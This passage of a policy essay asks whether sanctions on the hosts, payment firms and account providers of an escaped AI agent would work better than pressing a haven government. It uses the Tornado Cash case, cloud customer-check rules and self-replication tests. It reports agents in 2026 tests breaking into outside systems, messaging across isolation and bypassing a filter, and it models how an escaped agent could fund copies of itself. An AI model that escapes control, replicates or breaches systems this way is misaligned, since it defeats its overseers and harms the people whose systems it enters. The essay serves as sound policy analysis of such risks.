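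The pools are smart contracts, which are programs stored on the ledger that run when someone sends them money or a valid code. At first, their developers could rewrite them. In 2020 the developers gave up this power in a public ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, according to the appeal court's opinion in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024). After that, nobody could alter or delete at least twenty of the programs. People still ran other parts, including a website, and a group of token holders could vote on optional features. Middlemen called relayers submitted withdrawals for a fee, because a new address has no money for network charges.

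The U.S. Department of the Treasury's announcement of the listing, *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022), stated that more than $7 billion had been laundered through the mixer since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by North Korea's Lazarus Group. The $7 billion appears to count all the money that passed through the mixer, licit or illicit. *Tornado Cash is coming back?*, an audit by the blockchain data company Bitquery, puts ether deposits up to the end of June 2022 at about $7.4 billion. *Crypto privacy after sanctions* (Wu and Bear, 2026) cites an estimate that about 70 per cent of the volume was not illicit.

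The legal ground was that Tornado Cash had "materially assisted" or given technological support to foreign cyber theft. From that day Americans could not send money to the mixer or take it out without a licence. The U.S. Treasury also wrote that sanctions are meant "to bring about a positive change in behavior", an aim that is hard to apply to a program nobody can rewrite.

### Code that nobody can own

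Six users sued, including one who had donated to Ukraine's war effort through the mixer so that Russian hackers could not trace the gift to him. A federal court in Texas ruled for the Treasury in August 2023, but the Fifth Circuit, the appeal court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reversed the decision on 26 November 2024.

The 1977 statute behind most American sanctions lets the president block "property" in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The judges read property as something a person can own, and owning it as requiring at least some control, including the power to keep others out. Nobody has that power over the pools. Even with the sanctions in force, North Korean hackers could collect what they had deposited. The pools were therefore not property, and the Treasury had no authority to block them.

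The Treasury had argued that its regulations count contracts and services "of any nature whatsoever" as property. Willett replied that a contract needs two parties, and that someone using a pool has no other party to contract with. The lower court had compared the pools to a vending machine, which makes an offer to anyone with a coin, but a vending machine, unlike the pools, has an owner who can unplug it. Willett also rejected the argument about services, because a service involves human effort and the pools were only a tool.

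The ruling covers only programs that nobody can change, not those that the developers could still disconnect. The court did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" that the government could list. Willett conceded that leaving uncontrollable technology outside sanctions has "real-world downsides", but he thought only Congress could fix the statute.

On 21 March 2025 the Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list, citing "novel legal and policy issues", according to Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*. Government lawyers argued in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Notice* (2025) to the Texas court that the case was now moot. The users who had sued still wanted a judgment, because without one the Treasury could list the mixer again. The court issued one that April.

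The American government had lost its legal hold on the pools, but it could still sanction and prosecute the people who built them. Greenbacker, Hutchison and colleagues (2025) noted in *A Whirlwind of Change*, a week after the delisting, that one founder, Roman Semenov, was still on the list and that the prosecutions were continuing. A Dutch court had already sentenced Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison for money laundering. In August 2025 an American jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmission business, but could not agree on the laundering charge.

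### What the listing did to the mixer

Use of Tornado Cash fell steeply after the listing. Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, put the drop in transactions at about 72 per cent, while Wu and Bear put it at 97 per cent for the main version of the mixer. Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, found a drop of more than 90 per cent within a month on three blockchains. These researchers compared different periods and versions of the mixer, which probably explains most of the spread. Even so, 487 addresses deposited ether worth about $63 million in the first eight weeks, according to *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022).

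The programs kept running unchanged, but many people involved with them left. Three of the largest relayers stopped within days, and seven of the ten largest never came back, according to Bitquery. Ethermine, the group of miners that had added the most Tornado Cash transactions to the ledger, stopped processing them. Brownworth and colleagues found that cooperation with the sanctions was strongest among users and weaker among participants further removed from them. When the Texas court ruled for the Treasury in 2023, several large firms that assemble transactions into blocks began excluding the mixer's transactions. Two other firms then assembled more than half of the blocks that still included them.

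Lawful users seem to have left more readily than thieves. According to Wu and Bear, the share of depositors who had received their money from the big exchanges, which check their customers, fell from about 14 per cent before the listing to under 3 per cent afterwards. They also cite a study finding that attackers used the mixer in 78 per cent of Ethereum security incidents between the listing and mid-2025. Some lawful users moved to Railgun, a rival that has screened deposits against lists of stolen money since 2023 and handled about 70 per cent of such transactions by 2025.

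The thieves who kept using the pools had less of other people's money to hide among, at least for a while. Bitquery's data show the ether held in the pools falling from about 214,000 to 88,000 in the quarter of the listing, then rising again from the end of 2022. Cristodaro and colleagues instead describe a continuing outflow, but the New York researchers, like Bitquery, found money returning to every pool except the one for the largest deposits.

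Sources also disagree about what happened after the delisting. Cristodaro and colleagues, whose data end on 19 June 2025, saw no real rebound. Bitquery, which followed the Ethereum pools until August 2026, found that deposits rose by about two thirds in April 2025, the first full month after the delisting, and reached a record 11,419 in July 2026. Much of the disagreement comes from the different end dates and from scale, because a rise of two thirds from a very low level barely shows on a chart that also includes 2022. The record also overstates the recovery, because almost two thirds of that month's deposits were of the smallest size and carried less than 1 per cent of the ether. About a third fewer people use the mixer than before the listing. *The TOP Takeover*, by the cryptocurrency-tracing company TRM Labs, shows Tornado Cash's share of all mixing falling from 59 per cent to about 16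 per cent after the listing and recovering to more than 40 per cent by late 2025.

So a listing can drive people away from a service that no government can switch off, because those who use and maintain it have something to lose. An agent's suppliers do too, but we can't infer from the 90 per cent fall that a listing would work as well against an agent. A mixer needs many users, so it works less well for everyone when the lawful ones leave. An agent needs only enough suppliers to keep running, which might mean a single host that ignores the listing.

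### A freeze, a travel ban and a petition

The ruling in *Van Loon* would probably not protect an AI agent from American sanctions. An agent consists of a model, which is a large file of numbers, and ordinary programs that let the model act. Both run on a machine that somebody owns and can unplug, so the vending machine comparison fits an agent better than it fits the pools.

The statute also requires a foreign interest in the property, and this condition is harder to apply. If an agent escaped from a Californian company, the agent's files may still belong to that company, and the president cannot use this statute to block a purely American asset. It is also unclear who owns money that an escaped agent has earned, which might belong to the company that deployed the agent or to nobody.

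A freeze would have some effect wherever a person or firm holds the money. A government could publish the agent's cryptocurrency addresses, as the Treasury did with the mixer's, and exchanges would refuse payments from them. Stablecoin issuers could block any of their tokens held at those addresses. The agent would lose those coins, but it could create another address in seconds.

A travel ban would do nothing. Border officers stop people, whereas a copy of a file crosses a frontier in ordinary internet traffic.

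An agent seeking delisting could write to the Ombudsperson and answer questions in an interview. But there might be a hundred copies of it, and a promise from one would not bind the others. Officials would also struggle to say which software they had listed, because a slightly altered model is technically a different file but behaves in much the same way.

The Security Council could still name an agent in a resolution, but it would have to create new sanctions, because the 1267 list covers only those associated with ISIL or Al-Qaida. Naming the agent would make clear to everyone that they must not supply it, as naming ISIL does. But the duties and penalties would fall on people and firms. Only they have bank accounts to freeze, reputations to protect and a reason to ask for removal, so their names would be the useful ones to list.

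### What an agent would need, and from whom

| What the agent needs | Who supplies it | How the supplier might find out |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Cloud companies, smaller firms that rent out processors, resellers | Identity checks; unusual patterns of use |
| Hosting | Server rental companies, registrars of web addresses, carriers | Complaints about abuse |
| Money | Exchanges, stablecoin issuers, payment companies, customers who buy the agent's work | Customer checks; tracing of payments |
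| Accounts | Email, telephone and cloud providers; people who lend their names and documents | Document checks; reports of fraud |

Accounts matter more than their place in the table suggests, because most suppliers of compute and payments ask for one. An agent has no passport, so where a supplier checks identity properly, the agent needs forged papers or a person willing to stand in for it. North Korea's remote programmers have the same problem and rely on the same sort of helper. Such a helper usually knows something is wrong, which makes him a more obvious candidate for listing than the cloud company he misleads.

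A small model runs on a single good gaming computer, which the agent's helper could keep in a spare bedroom. The most capable models need several expensive processors working together for each copy, and these processors are mostly in data centres.

### Whether agents can obtain these things

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published RepliBench, a set of tasks covering the separate skills an agent would need to copy itself and keep running. None of the five models tested posed a credible threat of doing so. They could rent cloud servers but struggled to pass identity checks and set up lasting copies.

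Later that year the institute reported that success on its self-replication tasks had risen from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. It cautioned that the tasks were simplified and that models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions, where firms watch for fraud and close suspicious accounts. An agent could also score 60 per cent on the tasks and still fail in most real attempts, because it would need every skill at once and a single failure could end the attempt. But models have become considerably more capable since then.

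In November 2024, METR, an American organisation that measures what AI systems can do, analysed whether AI agents could reach large numbers by earning money, for example by fraud, and spending it on compute to run more copies. It found no decisive barrier, and thought the authorities might find it hard to shut down agents spread over many hidden sites. The analysis was about what is possible and used rough estimates at several steps. No agent is publicly known to have supported itself this way.

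Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack's apparent purpose was to find out how the test was scored. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests. One model had published a harmful software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a further case in September, and OpenAI reported that an agent in a training run had bypassed a filter and queried an outside chatbot.

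In all of these cases, the agents broke into other people's systems rather than buying access, so there was no seller to list. They also weren't rogue agents in the full sense, because they ran on computers that their developers provided and could switch off. A sanctions committee looking for the supplier of their compute would have found those developers, OpenAI and Anthropic.

An agent that can break into a company's servers may be able to run there without paying anyone, at least until the company notices, which weakens the case for relying on a list of suppliers. But stolen compute is unreliable because its owner wants it back, so an agent that wants to keep running has reason to prefer a willing supplier.

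### Customer checks for compute

A cloud company can refuse a listed customer only if it checks its customers' identities, as banks must. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring companies that rent out computing infrastructure, and their foreign resellers, to run such checks, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm.

President Trump first ordered know-your-customer rules for cloud providers in January 2021, after Russian hackers broke into American government networks in the SolarWinds attack. The cloud industry objected and the work stalled. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) describes the version that the Biden administration revived. Providers would collect names, addresses, payment details, telephone numbers and IP addresses, and identify the real owners behind an account. They would also report foreign customers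 who trained large AI models. The government could order a provider to close a malicious customer's account or refuse to open one.

Allison and Triolo expected final rules by the end of 2024, but none appeared. A House bill drafted in January 2026, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (Gottheimer, 2026), would require the Commerce Department to issue rules within 180 days of enactment that make providers verify their foreign customers. Congress does not appear to have passed it. American cloud companies therefore still mostly decide for themselves what to check, beyond the ordinary ban on serving listed parties.

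Either measure would help against a rogue agent, though neither was designed for one. Both apply to foreigners, so an agent that used an American's identity or an American shell company might escape notice. The 2024 proposal would have required reports about training, but an escaped agent needs only to run a model that is already trained. Gottheimer's bill would not cover an agent with no state behind it, because the bill requires providers to alert the intelligence agencies only about customers associated with a "specified foreign entity", a tax-code term that mainly covers organisations linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

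The checks may be weak. Allison and Triolo point out that providers would depend on customers for some of the information. Providers outside the United States would also be free to ask nothing. Three American companies had about two thirds of the world market in 2024, so strict checks would be a real obstacle for an agent that needed a lot of compute, but an agent that needed only a little could get enough from the rest of the market.

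But a legal duty would also help by defining what a careful cloud company does, making it possible to say which companies are careless.

### The willing, the negligent, the deceived and the robbed

Suppliers differ in how much they know, and this ought to decide how a government treats them.

| Supplier | What it knows | Example | Fair to list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing | Who the customer is, or enough to guess | A host that ignores a police warning about an agent | Yes |
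| Negligent | Nothing, because it skipped ordinary checks | A firm that rents processors to anyone with a working card | Only if it carries on after a warning |
| Deceived | Nothing, despite proper checks | A cloud company shown a convincing forged passport | No |
| Robbed | Nothing, and it never agreed to supply anything | A company whose servers the agent has broken into | No |

Existing sanctions criteria do not distinguish companies that knowingly help a rogue agent from those it deceives. The UN's definition of association does not mention knowledge, and neither does the phrase "materially assisted", which the US Treasury used against Tornado Cash. Under either wording, a government could probably list a deceived cloud company as well as a willing one. A company that the agent robbed has the best defence, because it gave no support and listing it would freeze a victim's assets.

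The American criterion would be the easiest to use today. It covers support for cyber-enabled activity from abroad that threatens national security or the economy and involves large-scale theft of money, trade secrets or personal data. It would apply to a foreign host that knowingly kept an agent online while it carried out such thefts. A host running an escaped agent that had not yet stolen anything probably would not qualify. The government would have to rely on prosecution or regulation to deal with an American host, because the statute is aimed at foreign interests.

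Negligence is the hardest case. A government could argue that agents will go to careless firms, and that listing one would push the others to check their customers. But a freeze is supposed to prevent future harm, and a firm that closes the agent's account and starts checking its customers poses no further danger. A fine punishes past carelessness without cutting off the firm's lawful customers. The al-Barakaat case shows how a mistaken listing can harm those customers.

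Investigators can tell most deceived suppliers from willing ones by warning them. If an investigator shows a cloud company that one of its customers is an escaped agent, a deceived company will close the account, which may make listing it unnecessary. A company that refuses has become a willing supplier. Warning a terrorist financier defeats the purpose of listing him, because he will move his money. A warning also gives a dishonest host time to change names and transfer servers, as Stark Industries did before the EU listed it, so a government that already has good evidence of complicity should list the company without notice.

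### When a firm's own agent pays a listed party

Listing an agent's suppliers would also create risks for ordinary businesses, whose AI agents now buy things without human approval. In 2026 the Treasury published two more cryptocurrency addresses belonging to Iran's central bank, after Tether and American law enforcement had frozen about $344 million held at them. Enzer, Fletcher and colleagues (2026) ask in *So Your AI Agent Sent Stablecoin to an Iranian Wallet* who would be liable if a company's AI agent had made a routine payment to such an address.

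The company would probably be listed. It can face an American civil penalty even if no employee saw the payment. When deciding whether to penalise a firm, officials consider whether it had proper controls, fixed the problem and reported itself. Criminal liability requires wilful conduct, but a firm that deliberately avoids checking may meet that test.

Enzer and colleagues, lawyers in private practice, expect officials to ask who controlled the payment, who knew or could have known about the recipient, and who benefited. They therefore expect the deployer, meaning whoever funded the agent's wallet and set its goals and spending limits, to face enforcement first. A company that holds the wallet's keys or approves its transactions may also be exposed, as may a stablecoin issuer that can freeze funds. Developers of unchangeable code that they no longer control face less risk. These are predictions,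 since there had been no enforcement action of this kind when they wrote.

Suppose a firm gives its AI purchasing agent a monthly budget, and the agent rents processors from a listed host in St Petersburg because they are cheap. An American or British firm risks a fine even if it had no reason to suspect the host, whereas an EU firm in that position would normally not be fined.

Now suppose the agent has escaped the firm's control and pays the same host with money it earned elsewhere. The firm neither approves the payment nor gains from it, so two of the three considerations favour the firm. But the firm did start the agent, and may have left it with working accounts and passwords. The firm's position would be much better if it had cancelled these and reported the escape at once. American officials treat self-reporting as a strong mitigating factor, and an honest cloud company cannot turn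 the agent away until somebody tells it about the escape.

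## Pressing the haven government or listing the suppliers: the argument tested

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to put a rogue agent's suppliers on a sanctions list. Several authors have come close, mostly by suggesting duties for cloud companies and payment firms that would apply before any agent escapes.

### What others have proposed

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed letting the US government require sellers of large amounts of compute to turn away "entities of concern", in effect a sanctions list for the cloud. It acknowledged that the scheme would miss models that need less compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposed that large providers refuse any unverified customer above a set threshold. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) suggested making cloud companies legally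 liable, so that they would look for rogue agents on their machines and switch them off. It acknowledged that this would do little against an agent that could fool the monitoring.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want governments to be able to halt dangerous AI work. Their paper, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), comes closest to a plan for an agent already at large. They suggest that cloud companies, financial services and online work platforms verify their customers' identities, or at least check that they are human, and that publicity campaigns urge people not to cooperate with rogue agents. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests that courts may come to expect reasonable care from people who carry out tasks for an agent. Someone asked by an agent to accept a huge transfer of money would then be negligent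 if they made no enquiries.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes setting limits before an agent starts work. The agent's operator would fix how many copies it may make, on which hosts, and what each may spend, and the system would not act for an unregistered copy. This would restrain an agent that stays inside the system, but it would stop one that has escaped only if sellers generally refused unregistered customers.

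Sanctions in the ordinary sense appear less often. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models sanctions on the AI itself, such as fines, caps on electricity and compute, or loss of internet access. In the model, even an AI that cares nothing for people buys what it wants instead of stealing it, as long as the threat of sanctions is credible. The threat isn't credible if imposing the sanctions would harm people more than the theft would. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) doubts that penalties can deter agents, because by default they value neither money nor freedom. This is a good objection to fines, but it is weak against cutting off compute, which stops an agent from running even if the threat doesn't deter it.

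Other proposals rely on pressure between states. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Serious violations would go to a multilateral enforcement body, and states, but not the agency itself, could respond with export controls and loss of access to shared compute. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want rival states to threaten sabotage to deter each other from pursuing destabilising AI projects. Both plans mainly concern governments and developers that build dangerous systems, with little on the company that rents a server to an agent nobody controls.

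Politicians, too, have mostly focused on developers. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July 2026, would let the US government order leading AI companies to shut down dangerous models, with penalties of up to $20 million per violation (Washington Examiner, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*). *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a wider American debate about how to hold those companies liable. When the Security Council met on AI that September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for common testing standards and international reporting of serious incidents (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio asked for licensing of the most advanced AI (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026). Neither seems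 to have asked for sanctions on hosts.

### Six premises

The argument for listing suppliers, put as strongly as possible, has six premises:

1. A rogue agent depends on things it must buy.
2. Governments can identify the sellers.
3. The sellers fear exclusion from foreign markets more than a haven government does.
4. Replacement sellers are scarce or expensive.
5. A listing can come before the agent has moved or multiplied.
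6. The haven government will not protect the sellers.

If all six hold, listing should work better than pressing the government. If one fails, listing may still do some good, but the case for preferring it gets much weaker.

The argument assumes that an agent must buy what it needs. This is probably true of an agent that runs a large model in one place, but doubtful for a small agent that can make do with hijacked machines. The agents that caused trouble in the summer of 2026 bought nothing, because they broke into other people's systems. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) warns that once an agent spreads in this way, there is no single off switch. Still, an agent that needs reliable processors has reason to pay for them. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) counts mere access to cryptocurrency as a dangerous capability, partly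 because it is a step towards acquiring compute.

**Governments can identify the sellers.** Public registers show which company holds an internet address, so an investigator who sees an agent's traffic can often name its host. This is harder if the agent uses a virtual private network (VPN), which hides where traffic comes from. The administrator of First VPN Service, which sold to ransomware gangs, used false names to rent its servers, partly from companies that might otherwise have refused him, according to Mondaq's *OFAC Targets Cybercrime Enablers Supporting Ransomware Attacks Against Americans* (2026). An investigator tracing those servers would have found companies he had deceived.

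Customer checks are supposed to prevent this. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) argues that paid services tie users to an identity through their payment details and can ban abusers. ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, was less hopeful in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024). It pointed out that attackers also use stolen cards or hijack honest customers' accounts, and that they will lie to anyone who asks who they are. The Legal 500's *Artificial Intelligence And OFAC Sanctions* (2026) notes that AI can produce false identities and company papers, which makes lying easier. Governments will therefore often find a seller, but the seller may well have been deceived, in which case a warning would serve better than a listing.

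**Sellers fear exclusion more than governments do.** Ordinary companies take American lists seriously. In August 2025 the United States listed Kimberly Prost, a judge at the International Criminal Court and formerly the UN's first Ombudsperson, for her part in allowing an investigation of American personnel in Afghanistan. Whittaker (2026) reports in *It sure looks like the Trump administration is weaponizing sanctions* that her Amazon account was shut, her credit card stopped working and she could not load her Microsoft-hosted email. Washington did not need the consent of her own government or the Dutch one. The case also shows that a government can use this power against a judge whose rulings it dislikes.

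But companies like Amazon and Microsoft would not knowingly keep a rogue agent online. Bulletproof hosts might, but many of them have already found ways to operate without Western banks. Their carriers and data centres have more to lose, so governments can threaten those instead. Governments also differ in how they respond to pressure, as Libya and the Taliban did when the Council demanded suspects from each. The premise holds for banks, cloud companies and most carriers, but is weakest for the willing hosts, which most deserve listing.

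**The case for listing suppliers assumes that replacements are scarce or expensive.** Stark Industries reopened under a new name nine days after the EU listed it. An agent could also split its business among several suppliers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares AI developers who might split a training run between several cloud companies with money launderers who split a payment to stay below a reporting threshold. Splitting would be easier for agents than for developers, because each copy of an agent can be a separate small customer.

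Supporters of listing can reply that few hosts are willing to ignore the police. In October 2026, officials seized the web domain of Virtualine, a Russian-speaking bulletproof host. *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Virtualine had taken almost a fifth of the illicit payments that researchers had tracked that year. If the market is that concentrated, action against a handful of hosts could raise prices for everyone who needs one. But seizing a domain does not remove the servers behind it, and about four fifths of the tracked payments went elsewhere. Agents that need racks of advanced processors would probably have fewer replacements to choose from, because few bulletproof hosts are likely to own such hardware.

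**The argument assumes that a listing can come quickly enough.** First VPN Service had advertised on criminal forums since 2014, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Malware and Infrastructure Providers Supporting Ransomware Attacks Against Americans* (2026). The Treasury listed it in July 2026, two months after European police took down its website and servers. An AI agent might copy itself to another country in an afternoon. A government may also learn of an incident late. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website in June 2026, and the company told the government only months later, in a message to a general email address, according to 444's *A nagy AI-cégek figyelmeztették a világ vezetői hatalmait* (2026).

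Governments can list faster, as they did with al-Barakaat, but haste makes mistakes more likely. A cloud company listed by mistake could wait more than a year for the Ombudsperson's procedure to clear it, if it had access to an Ombudsperson. Governments could save time by agreeing criteria and drafting orders in advance, but much of the speed would have to come from warnings and customer checks, which do not depend on finding anyone guilty.

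**The haven government will not protect the sellers.** This assumption may not hold, because some governments employ the criminals they fail to arrest. Britain has accused a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, of working with cybercriminals and a company called IMPULS to recruit hackers from universities, according to The Hacker News' *U.S. Sanctions First VPN Service and Malware Cryptor Seller Over Ransomware Support* (2026). A state that values such partners can help a listed hosting provider find a bank and premises.

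This protection has limits, since Russian police arrested two of Aeza's owners over a drug market. A government might also have less reason to tolerate a rogue agent than a criminal gang. Gangs in Russia generally leave Russian companies alone so that the police will leave them alone, and nobody can make that bargain for software that nobody controls. But a government that thinks the agent is useful, or that it can control the agent, may protect the host anyway, in which case listing the host indirectly presses the government.

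### An invented budget

The first and fourth premises matter most to an agent's finances, which a simple example can show. All the figures here are invented.

One copy of an agent earns $300 a month from online work and pays $200 for compute. Governments then list several cheap hosts, and the rest raise their prices by a fifth, which brings the copy's compute bill to $240. Exchanges and cloud companies become more careful, so the copy loses an average of one account every two months. Each costs $150 to replace, which adds $75 a month.

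| Situation | Compute | Replacing accounts | Total spending | Left from $300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the listing | $200 | $0 | $200 | $100 |
| Higher prices only | $240 | $0 | $240 | $60 |
| Lost accounts only | $200 | $75 | $275 | $25 |
| Both | $240 | $75 | $315 | –$15 |
| Both, but compute is stolen or a state provides it | $0 | $75 | $75 | $225 |

The copy can survive either effect alone but not both. It loses accounts only if companies check their customers, so a list without such checks would leave it with $60 a month to spare.

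The result is also sensitive to small changes. The copy would break even if it earned 5 per cent more, or if compute had cost $187.50 before the listing instead of $200. Over the long run, the price of a given amount of computing has usually fallen by more than that in a year. A copy with $900 in savings could also cover a loss of $15 a month for five years.

If the copy gets its compute free, a rise in the price of hosting has no effect on it. It then has $225 left each month, more than twice as much as before the listing. Companies would have to close two of its accounts a month, four times the assumed rate, to use up its earnings. The result therefore depends most on the assumption that the copy pays for its compute. If it does pay, shifts in prices and earnings can change the result in either direction.

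The example leaves out growth. Before the listing, a copy could save enough in two months to pay for another copy's first month. If the listing only raised prices, this would take four months, because the copy would need $240 and could save only $60 a month. A listing could therefore slow the agent's spread considerably even if it bankrupted no copies, which might give investigators time to find the agent.

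### Four places an agent might run

Who can switch the agent off depends on where it runs.

| Where the agent runs | Who can stop it | What pressure reaches them |
|---|---|---|
| A private host in an indifferent state | The host, its carriers and the local police | A warning, then a listing; a request to the government |
| A state-owned data centre | The government | Sanctions on the state, with an offer to lift them |
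| Hijacked machines in many countries | The machines' owners, internet providers and police | Warnings and software repairs |
| Privately owned hardware | The owner and the local police | Criminal law; a listing if the owner has assets abroad |

Listing is most likely to work against a private host in an indifferent state. The government gains nothing from the agent and has no reason to rescue the host. Other states can warn the host and its carriers, and list those that refuse to act. But an indifferent government may also be easy to persuade. It might send the police if another state offered evidence and technical help, and unplugging the server would stop that copy of the agent at once. Pressing the government takes little effort in this case, so other states have little reason to limit themselves to one strategy.

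A government that owns the data centre is both haven and supplier. It can pay the staff from taxes, use a state bank and forbid the carrier to cut the connection. Listing the data centre might make spare parts and new processors harder to get, but machines already installed could keep running for years. Pressure has to reach the government, and the Targeted Sanctions Consortium's results suggest that a narrow demand, such as shutting down a particular agent, has a better chance than a broad one.

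This demand is also harder to verify than the one in resolution 1267. Everyone could have seen whether the Taliban had put bin Laden on a plane, but a government can shut down an agent in front of inspectors and keep a copy of the file on a disk. If lifting the sanctions required proof that the agent was gone, nobody could supply it, and a government that expected the sanctions to continue regardless would have little reason to comply. A demand that the government stop running the agent and admit inspectors to its data centre would be more realistic, although the government could still hide a copy.

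Neither strategy does much about an agent running on hijacked machines in many countries, because the machines' owners are victims and no single government shelters the agent. *Human Indignity* (2018) quotes a similar legal argument about software that controls companies. If copies exist in three jurisdictions, court action against two of them has no effect on the third. The people who can help are those able to find infected machines and repair the weakness that let the agent in. Listing could still play a small part if somebody abroad sold the agent hacking tools. The Treasury listed one such seller, a Belarusian who disguised malware as safe programs, alongside First VPN Service.

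Barnett and colleagues think it may not be technically feasible to shut down an agent that has spread widely across personal computers. Vermeer, of the research institute RAND, studied three options the United States could use alone against a rogue AI that had spread around the world: electromagnetic pulses from high in the atmosphere, a global internet shutdown and specialised AI built to fight the rogue one. He deliberately left out more local measures, such as action against particular hosts. The first two options could do enormous damage to everyone else, so governments have good reason to stop an agent while it still depends on a few suppliers.

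When copies of the agent run on privately owned hardware, the hardware's owner can switch them off but may not want to. He might be a paid helper, an enthusiast or someone who thinks he is rescuing the agent. If the police in his country are willing to act, they need a warrant, not a sanctions listing. A listing might frighten an owner abroad who has savings and a career to protect, but it would probably not sway one who acts out of conviction. Listing the shop that sold him the computer would come too late to stop the purchase. He still has to pay for electricity, though, and if the agent reimburses him, investigators may be able to trace the payments.

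### Why a list still depends on governments

Listing suppliers bypasses only the haven government, and only in part, though supporters sometimes present it as a way around governments in general. A Lawfare discussion of Europe's dependence on American technology emphasises that the US government, not the provider, has the power to cut off a cloud customer under sanctions law. Other governments must make their own companies cut off listed customers too. A hosting provider inside the haven can ignore a foreign list for as long as its own government lets it. Listing therefore requires many governments to cooperate, while pressure on a haven requires only that haven's government to give in.

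A UN list would bind the haven as well, but the Security Council is far from creating one. Security Council Report (2026) found that the Council had issued only one statement on technology as a subject in its own right, in October 2024, and none on cybersecurity. Estonia drafted a statement on cybersecurity in 2021 but gave up because members disagreed on issues including how international law applies online. States that write to the Council about cyberattacks rarely ask it to find a threat to the peace under Article 39, a finding it needs before it can impose sanctions.

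The great powers also disagree about AI. At the September 2026 meeting, the American representative said the Council should not establish "a global regulatory scheme", while China's representative asked for better emergency response and cooperation across borders, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. A resolution against one dangerous agent might still pass, since it would not regulate any country's industry. It would be much less likely to pass if the agent ran in the territory of a permanent member or an ally, because vetoes let states shield themselves and their friends, as *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) points out in connection with nuclear weapons. A veto can also weaken an existing sanctions list. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions on North Korea, according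 to the Stimson Center. The sanctions stayed in force, but the committee lost its investigators.

One UN precedent combines pressure on governments with duties for suppliers. Resolution 1540 of 2004 requires every state to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors. It does not impose sanctions, according to the Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540*. A similar resolution on rogue agents could oblige every state to require customer checks for compute and to criminalise knowingly hosting such an agent. States could then review one another's compliance, as FATF members do with their money-laundering laws. The precedent is only partly encouraging. According to the United Nations (2025), Council members complained in August 2025 of political deadlock in the 1540 committee, which could not agree on a work programme or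 fill vacant expert posts.

### When the two strategies help each other

Governments often use both measures at once. In August 2026 the United States listed a group of alleged Iranian hackers as part of a much larger economic campaign against Tehran (Starks, 2026, *Treasury sanctions alleged Iranian hackers as part of 'economic D-Day'*). With a rogue agent, the threat of listing local companies could give an indifferent government a reason to act. Ministers who care little about an agent that attacks foreigners may still care a great deal whether their country's largest data centre can buy processors. Evidence gathered for a listing, such as server addresses and payment records, would also make the demand on the government more precise.

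Broad sanctions on the haven can weaken a later listing. A host whose country has already lost its foreign banks and carriers has no foreign business left to protect, so listing it takes nothing more away. The threat of listing works best on companies that still trade abroad, which is a reason to try it before cutting off the whole economy.

Listing can also get in the way of a bargain with the government. If a host's owners are close to ministers, the government may demand the owners' removal from the list before it shuts the agent down. The states that listed them must then be able to remove them. The United States can remove a name from its own list quickly, but a UN removal may need fifteen governments to agree. Negotiators would want to settle in advance who could lift the listings and what the government would have to do first.

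The two strategies conflict most over secrecy. A government that is willing to raid a data centre needs the host to suspect nothing, and a public listing would give the agent's helpers time to copy it elsewhere. If the government is likely to cooperate, other states should ask it privately for a raid and publish the names afterwards. They should publish without notice if officials there are likely to warn the host. RAND's *Infinite Potential*, a set of exercises in which participants advised an American president during a global cyberattack by rogue agents, found that participants needed to know who was behind the attack before they could shape an international response. A real president would also need to know whether local police would keep a planned raid secret.
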